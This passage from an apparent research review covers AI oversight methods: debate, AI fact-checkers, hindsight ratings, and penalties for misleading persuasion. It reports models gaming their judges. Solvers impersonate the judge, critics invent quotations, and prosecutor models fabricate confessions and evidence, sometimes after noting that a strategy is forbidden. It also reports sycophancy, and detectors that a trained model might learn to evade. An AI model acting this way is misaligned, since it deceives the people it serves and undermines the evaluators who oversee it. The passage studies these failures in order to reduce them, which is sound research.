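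Combining judges' votes gave better results. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate with each other, but this did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of the answers. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges, which matched their human judges after debate and beat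 them when the researchers gave each AI judge a human profile. A developer can't assume that a protocol tested on people will work for the AI judges that often replace them.

### Help from an AI fact-checker

An assistant that checks facts is simpler than debate, in which the judge sees two opposing cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. Crowdworkers who could search the web matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of five or six raters per sentence raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7% without human raters.

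The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore took the raters' verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because the raters decided just 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

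They then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to raters on the uncertain sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw everything reached about 84% when the AI's verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing AI analyses side by side, like a one-round debate, prevented this over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

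In a larger follow-up, raters with quotations brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Comparing this with the earlier 89.3% probably overstates how much the quotations helped, because the same pool of raters had gained practice since then. When Jain and colleagues later tested the practised pool, unaided raters scored 82.7% individually, up from 75.1%. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full analysis with its confidence now made them less accurate.

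Recchia and colleagues found that people with AI help can do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options did better when its initial answer was wrong, but their overall advantage was not significant.

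In another experiment, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking each one on the web. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. GPT-4's own accuracy was 75%, and the ten people who worked without AI had also averaged 73%. Worse, checking made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias: after seeing the answer, people took support for any part of it as support for the whole.

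An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging: people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they talked to the model for longer. Much of the advantage could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve. Likewise, the raters in Jain and colleagues' study improved accuracy only where the AI was unsure.

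### How much better the labels can get

Ordinary raters can realistically expect to gain 5 to 10 points from voting, practice or a well-run debate. Specialists who review evidence over several rounds can gain far more, but Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to label 944 claims. When an AI checker already outperforms the raters, combining their judgments with the checker's has added two to four points.

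Even a large gain in raters' average accuracy may not prevent a model from learning to give wrong answers that raters approve. A rater's accuracy is an average over the answers in the test, while reinforcement learning shifts the model toward the answers that score best. As an invented example, suppose one wrong answer in ten is assertive before training, and training then makes all of them assertive because raters approve assertive ones more often. The table shows the share of wrong answers that different raters approve.

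| Raters | Plain wrong answers | Assertive wrong answers | All wrong answers before training | All wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, but unaffected by tone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Careful, but swayed by assertive wording | 10% | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Majority of three careful raters | 3% | 65% | 9% | 65% |

Before training, the careful raters look twice as good as the careless ones, and voting makes them look even better. After training, the careful raters approve twice as many wrong answers as the careless ones. A model can learn to cause the careful raters' mistake because they make it predictably, but it can't learn to cause the careless raters' mistakes, which are random. Voting makes the careful raters' mistake more likely, because when something fools most people, a majority of three is more likely to fall for it than a single rater.

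Real raters probably make both kinds of mistake. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made a predictable one by trusting assertive text, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. The debate experiments can't rule out the same problem, since their debaters weren't trained against the judges they faced. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their assigned statements test average cases rather than the worst claims a model could find. There is also evidence that oversight weakens as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

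To find out whether better raters would give a better training signal, a developer would have to test them again on answers from a model already trained against their judgments.

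## Training models on judgments improved by debate or hindsight

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Google DeepMind, with an AI judge instead of people. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model replaces RLHF's human raters. The researchers trained a model against the judge for many steps, with and without an opposing debater, and tracked whether the judge could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

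### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The tasks were competition mathematics problems with reference answers. The researchers used those answers to measure results but kept them out of the debate reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters:

1. As the solver, the model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and writes a short critique.
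3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one role can gain only if the other loses. Both rewards update the same network, and the judge never changes.

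The judge solved about 66% of the problems when it attempted them itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. For comparison, the researchers also trained one solver whose judge saw no critique and another using RLVR, with rewards based on the reference answers.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The critic may even lie, as long as this pushes the solver towards correct answers.

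### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. About 30% of the way through training, the solver impersonated the judge or the critic in roughly 90% of its solutions. In others, it claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted steps that the solver hadn't justified.

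With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between the ordinary judge and the reference answers:

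(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

That percentage is uncertain because it is based on three runs without a critic, four with a critic and only one with reference answers. If the true peak with reference answers were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' interval, the share would be about two-thirds.

The stability matters more than the two extra points. The table shows each method at its peak, which the researchers found using the reference answers. A developer without those answers can't find the peak. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy without a critic peaks at 72.6% and later drops to 60%. The reward is still rising, so a developer who relies on it will train past the peak. The model trained with debate would then be nearly 15 points more accurate, rather than two. The developer can't use the MCC to detect the drop either, because calculating it also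 requires the reference answers.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could by itself make the solver take longer to start exploiting the judge, so it would be fairer to compare debate with a solver trained alone at the reduced rate.

Simpler remedies did worse. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

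An experiment with a fifth of the training problems suggests why models exploit the judge so easily. Models trained on reference answers improved much more on the training problems than on new ones, but rewards from the judge carried over well to new problems. Kenton and colleagues infer that models generalise more easily at fooling the judge than at mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a related theorem that if an evaluator's errors follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to generalise in an undesirable way.

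### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Training with a critique still beat training without one, and letting the solver write a rebuttal helped further. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Rebuttals didn't help when the solver was trained with the normal judge. These results are encouraging for debate because extra argument from the stronger model partly made up for the judge's weakness.

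Training improved the one output that the developer would keep, but the arguments around it were often dishonest. In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Because both roles share a network, habits learned as the critic might also appear in the model's ordinary answers, and accuracy on mathematics problems can't show whether they do.

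Instructions had little lasting effect on either role. The critic's usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with the solver lowered its reward. In another experiment, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak.

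### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, because if the critic always wins, a correct solution earns no more than a wrong one. They fixed the problem by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. But some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the judge may miss them under the limit.

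A similar project had less success controlling the critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in problem difficulty and model strength between the two experiments. The Qwen3-30B model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, which came from the MATH dataset, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to make the task artificially harder. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and it updated all of the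 model's parameters.

Easy problems may encourage spurious objections. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic has a real error to report only 10% of the time, and it must invent errors to win more often. But the two projects differed in several ways, so this explanation is untested.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then becomes so aggressive that the judge approves only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls from 0.61 to 0.23. But a right answer still gets four times the average reward of a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. Training stops favouring them if the critic wins so often that this difference disappears.

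### When a critique helps at all

Before training on debates, a developer can check whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the solver. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. Both conditions held for three of the five model pairs. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, where the solver argued for its own answer without a critic.

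*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics and reported that debate improved on consultancy in five of eight cases. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, which average a score for identifying right answers and a score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Answer alone | With the solver's further arguments | With one critique | Full debate |
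|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
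| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy but did not beat showing the judge only the answer. The solver's further arguments had misled the judge, and the critic only offset their effect. Ordinary RLAIF is closest to showing only the answer, and compared with this baseline, a critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases.

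A judge can come to depend on even a helpful critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it correctly identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was often just accepting the critic's verdict. Their critic was not rewarded for winning. In the training game of Kenton and colleagues, the critic is rewarded more for objecting, so a judge this trusting would be easy to exploit.

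Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling up to 50 solutions per question and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then calculating how accurate the solver would be if it kept the solution the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference. This may not contradict the finding by Kenton and colleagues that the critic must train too, because choosing among a few dozen answers applies far less pressure than a long training run, in which a solver could learn which errors an unchanging critic misses. The main experiments also used only 28 questions.

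An earlier training experiment suggests that debate can help even when the debaters don't refute each other well. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for assigned answers about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants, which argue without an opponent, brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

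Much of the benefit of debate seems to have come from reading the case for both answers. Judges averaged 77% accuracy in debate and 75% when they read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with a single round, and so no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two. The experiment shows that training can make debates more informative, but it can't show whether a model would choose more truthful answers, because the researchers assigned the answers.

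### Ratings after the consequences

A rater may also judge better after seeing what an answer leads to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers in an online shop. A customer who needs an 8K television might ask which model has that resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the customer leaves happy and rates the conversation highly. The rating reflects how good the customer expects the purchase to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying.

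In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a separate model simulates what happens next. The evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing that outcome. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the evaluator and the outcomes during training.

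The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the buyer's requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item.

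| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally at first, but customers of the one trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that ratings given too early can hide harm. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so the 200 participants did not test 200 different conversations.

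The simulation didn't need to be very accurate. In a separate training experiment with Llama-2-7B, average utility was −0.71 with immediate ratings. With hindsight ratings, it was 0.18 when the large Llama model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the chatbot's own model did. Training on shopping also carried over slightly to a sycophancy test that measures how far answers shift with a user's preferences, where lower scores are better. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

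Hindsight works well for shopping advice because the buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. But someone who is told that Georgia grows the most peaches may never discover the mistake. If the model that simulates outcomes has learned the same falsehood, its simulation may even confirm the wrong answer.

### Describing a suggestible evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed ratings but tells the model how flawed they are. Each training prompt includes a description of its evaluator. After training, the developer describes a strict evaluator and hopes the model will answer to that evaluator's standard.

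They tested this on one-digit sums. A user offers an answer, such as 3 + 4 = 8, and the model must say whether it is correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, determines the reward for agreeing:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s |
| Right | Correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | Incorrect | 0 |

During training, s ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a higher reward than correcting it when s was above 1 (a label above 67%). After training, the researchers used a label of 0%, which had not appeared in training.

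Without labels, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly agreed with the user on 47.9% of all problems. The user was wrong about half the time, so the model accepted nearly every wrong answer. With labels, wrong agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help, so the model must have used the information in the labels. The method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the model remained as sycophantic as at the start.

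Ordinary training failed to help because, averaged over all evaluators, agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, the same as correcting it. A model without labels therefore gained no extra reward by abandoning its initial sycophancy. With labels, half the training range rewarded the truthful answer, and the model only had to extend that pattern from 33% down to 0%. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing with s at 0.25, a strict setting outside the training range. A developer whose raters all share the same blind spot would have no truthful examples to extend and no reliable test for choosing a version.

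A second experiment used more realistic text. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted writing with labels describing the slant, then asked it for an unbiased perspective. It gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from biased training.

Labels for real raters would be much less exact than a suggestibility percentage. Harris and colleagues argue that describing a rater's limits is still easier than giving perfect feedback. They acknowledge that a model might treat an ideal evaluator as implausible and keep answering for the evaluators from its training.

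### Human raters and disputed claims

The debaters in the earlier experiments with human judges hadn't trained against those judges, so nobody knows whether people would resist the capital letters and invented quotations that worked on the weakened AI judge. People also can't vote eight times on every answer in a long training run. A practical system would probably need an AI judge that imitates people, like the one Arnesen and colleagues built by fine-tuning GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts. The debaters could then exploit mistakes that the AI judge makes but people don't. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results while AI systems do the judging.

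In mathematics, a critic can point to the step where a solution goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective or unverifiable questions, sycophantic or merely plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones. Their experiment also didn't test for sycophancy, because its problems didn't include a user's opinion.

Success is also harder to measure because a disputed claim has no reference answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using the judgments of a more powerful model that is kept out of training as a proxy for the truth. This would expose a solver that exploits weaknesses only the smaller judge has, but it would miss any error that both judges make.

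## Training with penalties for misleading persuasion

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and reduce the reward whenever a model persuades the judge by misleading it. The judge can't apply this penalty itself, because a judge that noticed the misleading statement wouldn't have been misled by it. So the developer needs a separate detector, and training may teach the model to exploit that detector's mistakes too.

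### A prosecutor and a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this with records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence. One model plays the prosecutor and sees the list. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and sees only the background to the case and the prosecutor's arguments. The prosecutor argues for conviction in three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

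The researchers trained prosecutors with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the shift in the juror's belief:

reward = final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt

The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward didn't depend on whether the evidence was real or the defendant was guilty.

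Both prosecutors trained against a "stubborn" juror, whose belief started at 10% and who demanded decisive proof. Over 100 training steps, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, a trained prosecutor first relied mostly on real evidence, which raised the juror's belief to 45%. In the next round, it claimed to have a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place before 1914.

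The juror had little defence against this, because its prompt said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what the reward teaches than of how easily people would be fooled. The juror's scepticism also made the problem worse. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one, who asked for proof that the real evidence often couldn't provide.

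The habit carried over to conversations the models had not been trained on, in which they played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist giving advice. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

The researchers also used the juror's model as an auditor, with access to the evidence list, to check each game for 42 strategies that prosecutors might use to persuade the juror. They considered 11 of these unacceptable. Four distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misquoting a real item. The other seven are coercive, such as threatening the juror, misstating the burden of proof or dictating what the juror should believe.

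Across 8,800 games, inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating beliefs were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Logical argument was also associated with one, so honest persuasion could earn a high reward too, but the reward did not favour it over fabrication.

### A charge for each strategy

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 for each of the 11 strategies that the auditor found in a game. Without the formatting bonus, the reward is

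reward = belief shift − 0.3 × number of different misleading or coercive strategies

A prosecutor who shifts the juror's belief by 0.8 using three such strategies earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. One who shifts it by 0.4 honestly earns 0.4, so training favours the honest argument even though it is half as persuasive.

A single lie can still raise the prosecutor's score. If one invented confession increases the shift in the juror's belief from 0.4 to 0.8, the prosecutor scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for staying honest. The penalty lowers the score only when a strategy adds less than 0.3 to the shift. The auditor also counts each strategy only once per game, so further fabrications after the first add no penalty.

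The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training with the penalty. All these prosecutors had instructions listing the permitted and forbidden strategies. Before this training, some had also imitated 614 clean demonstrations, games GPT-5.4-mini played without using any of the 11 strategies.

| Preparation | Model size | Change in misleading or coercive strategies | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
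| Instructions | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Instructions | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Instructions and demonstrations | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Instructions and demonstrations | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalties made the prosecutor much less persuasive than it was with the original reward, which had increased the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Clean demonstrations recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, perhaps because they gave the prosecutor effective honest arguments to build on. Demonstrations written by the prosecutor's own base model helped little.

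Instructions and demonstrations reduced the forbidden strategies at first, but training on belief shift alone, without the penalty, soon brought them back. In some games, the prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it in its argument anyway.

Some of the drop in persuasiveness is desirable, because a juror should be less convinced once the fake confession is removed. A better measure of success would be whether the juror ends up closer to the conclusion that the full evidence supports, but the reward and the main results measure only movement towards conviction. The 11 strategies also don't include leaving out evidence that helps the defendant, so a prosecutor can avoid every penalty and still mislead the juror by choosing which true facts to present.

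### Why distortion fell less than coercion

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. The pattern was similar in the house-selling and nutrition conversations. Wei and colleagues report that distortion is harder to reduce but don't establish why.

One possible explanation is that the penalty counts each strategy once, however many times it is used. A prosecutor can delete a sentence telling the juror to be 90% sure and leave the rest of the argument intact. But a prosecutor with six invented facts has to remove all six to lower the penalty by 0.3. Removing five leaves the penalty unchanged and probably makes the argument less convincing.

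GRPO may add to the problem. If every argument in a group contains a fabrication, they all lose the same 0.3, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim separately would reward arguments with fewer fabrications. The auditor already lists those claims, so this would be easy to try.

The prosecutor may also fail to recognise some fabrications. Avoiding invented facts is harder than dropping coercive phrases, because it requires keeping track of what is in the evidence rather than just changing the wording.

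### Recognising a fabrication and avoiding one

Wei and colleagues tested directly whether models recognize their fabrications. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training on belief shift, then showed these claims to the model at all three stages and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence without the trial. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to the fabrication, and a judge interrupted to ask for a truthful answer.

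Training made the fabrications easier to identify as false, but it also made the models worse at recognising them. Later versions of each model accepted more of the same fabrications as true, and errors were more common in the middle of a trial.

The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, meaning the model fails to recognise that its claim is unsupported, and some is deception. The test can't separate the two cleanly. Every claim in it was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would also seem worse at recognising unsupported claims. A model questioned in the middle of a trial might also be answering to stay consistent with the prosecutor's story.

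They then trained the prosecutors to detect fabrications while still rewarding them for belief shift. The extra training used equal numbers of true and false items. Besides fabricated claims and real evidence, it included real evidence with one detail changed and reworded real evidence, so that length and style wouldn't reveal which items were true. The prosecutors learned to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misleading and coercive strategies as before.

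| Training | Recognition of fabrications | Misleading and coercive strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief shift | Got worse | Increased |
| The same reward, plus training in detection | Nearly perfect | About as many as with the reward alone |
| Reward for belief shift, minus penalties | No significant improvement | Fell by more than half |

This makes sense given what each kind of training rewards. Detection training rewards the model for labeling a claim correctly when asked, but the model still gets more reward if it uses the claim in court. The penalty discourages the model from using the claim but gives it no practice at judging the claim.

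Neither measurement can therefore replace the other in assessing truthful reporting. A prosecutor that recognises every fabrication but presents them anyway isn't reporting truthfully, and one that fabricates less under a penalty may have changed what it says without getting better at telling what is true. The recognition test also relies on the model's answers, so it would take a probe to find out whether the model's internal activations still separate true claims from false ones.

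### When the auditor is wrong

The same Qwen model acted as the juror, applied the penalties and measured the results. If the prosecutor learned to write fabrications that this model overlooks, they would go unpenalized and be left out of the reported totals. Part of the 56.7% reduction could then come from the prosecutor hiding its fabrications better.

There is some evidence against this. Computer science PhD students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some by prosecutors trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. However, the students saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, so they may have shown the same confirmation bias as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. The penalised games also came from halfway through training, when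 the prosecutor had had less opportunity to adapt.

The researchers got similar results with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror. This shows that the arguments also work on a juror other than the original one, but it doesn't test the auditor.

The auditor also had the advantage of a complete, numbered list of the facts the speaker was allowed to use, which nobody has in most real conversations. Wei and colleagues had the model match each claim against this list because it couldn't reliably spot fabrications when they simply asked it to.

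### Penalising the listener's false beliefs

A developer can instead penalise the result of a conversation, whatever strategy produced it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. A second model estimates what the buyer believes about features such as a garage or a garden. The penalty is based on a measure called belief misalignment:

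misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance beforehand) / number of the seller's messages

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the buyer's beliefs and the facts. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer starts out 50% sure it has one. If the seller remarks that the neighbours all park indoors, the buyer's confidence might rise to 90%. The distance would then grow by 0.4, even if the remark is true. If the seller instead admits there is no garage, the distance falls by 0.5. The measure can therefore catch misleading truths, which a count of false statements would miss.

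Belief misalignment also matched people's judgments of deception better than a count of false statements did. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with the count.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. These are the results on the house-selling task, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

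| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SFT on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| PPO to reduce misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned version, but it also reduced the task reward by about a quarter. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment less, with almost no loss of task reward. Telling models to be truthful was unreliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given that instruction scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison.

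The detector is again a language model with access to the facts, but it also has to estimate what the listener believes. If real buyers are more trusting than the simulated one, the penalty will be too small. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same measure for training and evaluation, so a seller that learned to exploit an error in those estimates would appear to have become more honest.

The two kinds of penalty also treat some statements differently. An invented fact that the listener doesn't believe carries a penalty of 0.3 in the trial game but none under belief misalignment.

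### Reading sycophancy from the reward model

Both of these penalties require someone to know the facts of each case. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to do without them by looking for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. They fitted a probe, which is a simple classifier, to the reward model's internal activations as it processed sycophantic and ordinary replies. With about 400 labelled examples, the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. Its score then reduces the reward:

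new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

This resembles the agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues, except that the deduction varies with the score.

In the test, users said they liked or disliked a poem and asked for comments. A model wrote up to 32 comments, and the one with the highest reward became the feedback. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but less with the new reward. Selecting with a second reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced this dependence, and adding the probe reduced it further.

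An early version of Papadatos and Freedman's probe treated all agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the Earth is round, because it was trained only on opinion questions. A model trained with that penalty would have learned to contradict users who were right. The researchers corrected this by adding claims with known answers and labelling agreement with a correct user as acceptable. The method therefore still needs known answers, but only for the examples used to train the probe.

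The result is promising but limited. Comments on a poem have no correct answer, so feedback that depends less on the user's opinion isn't necessarily more truthful. The experiment also used the new reward only to select among finished comments. The model that wrote them wasn't trained on it, so it couldn't learn which sycophantic comments the probe misses.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

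For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's context includes a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply admits this, and the deceptive one denies it.

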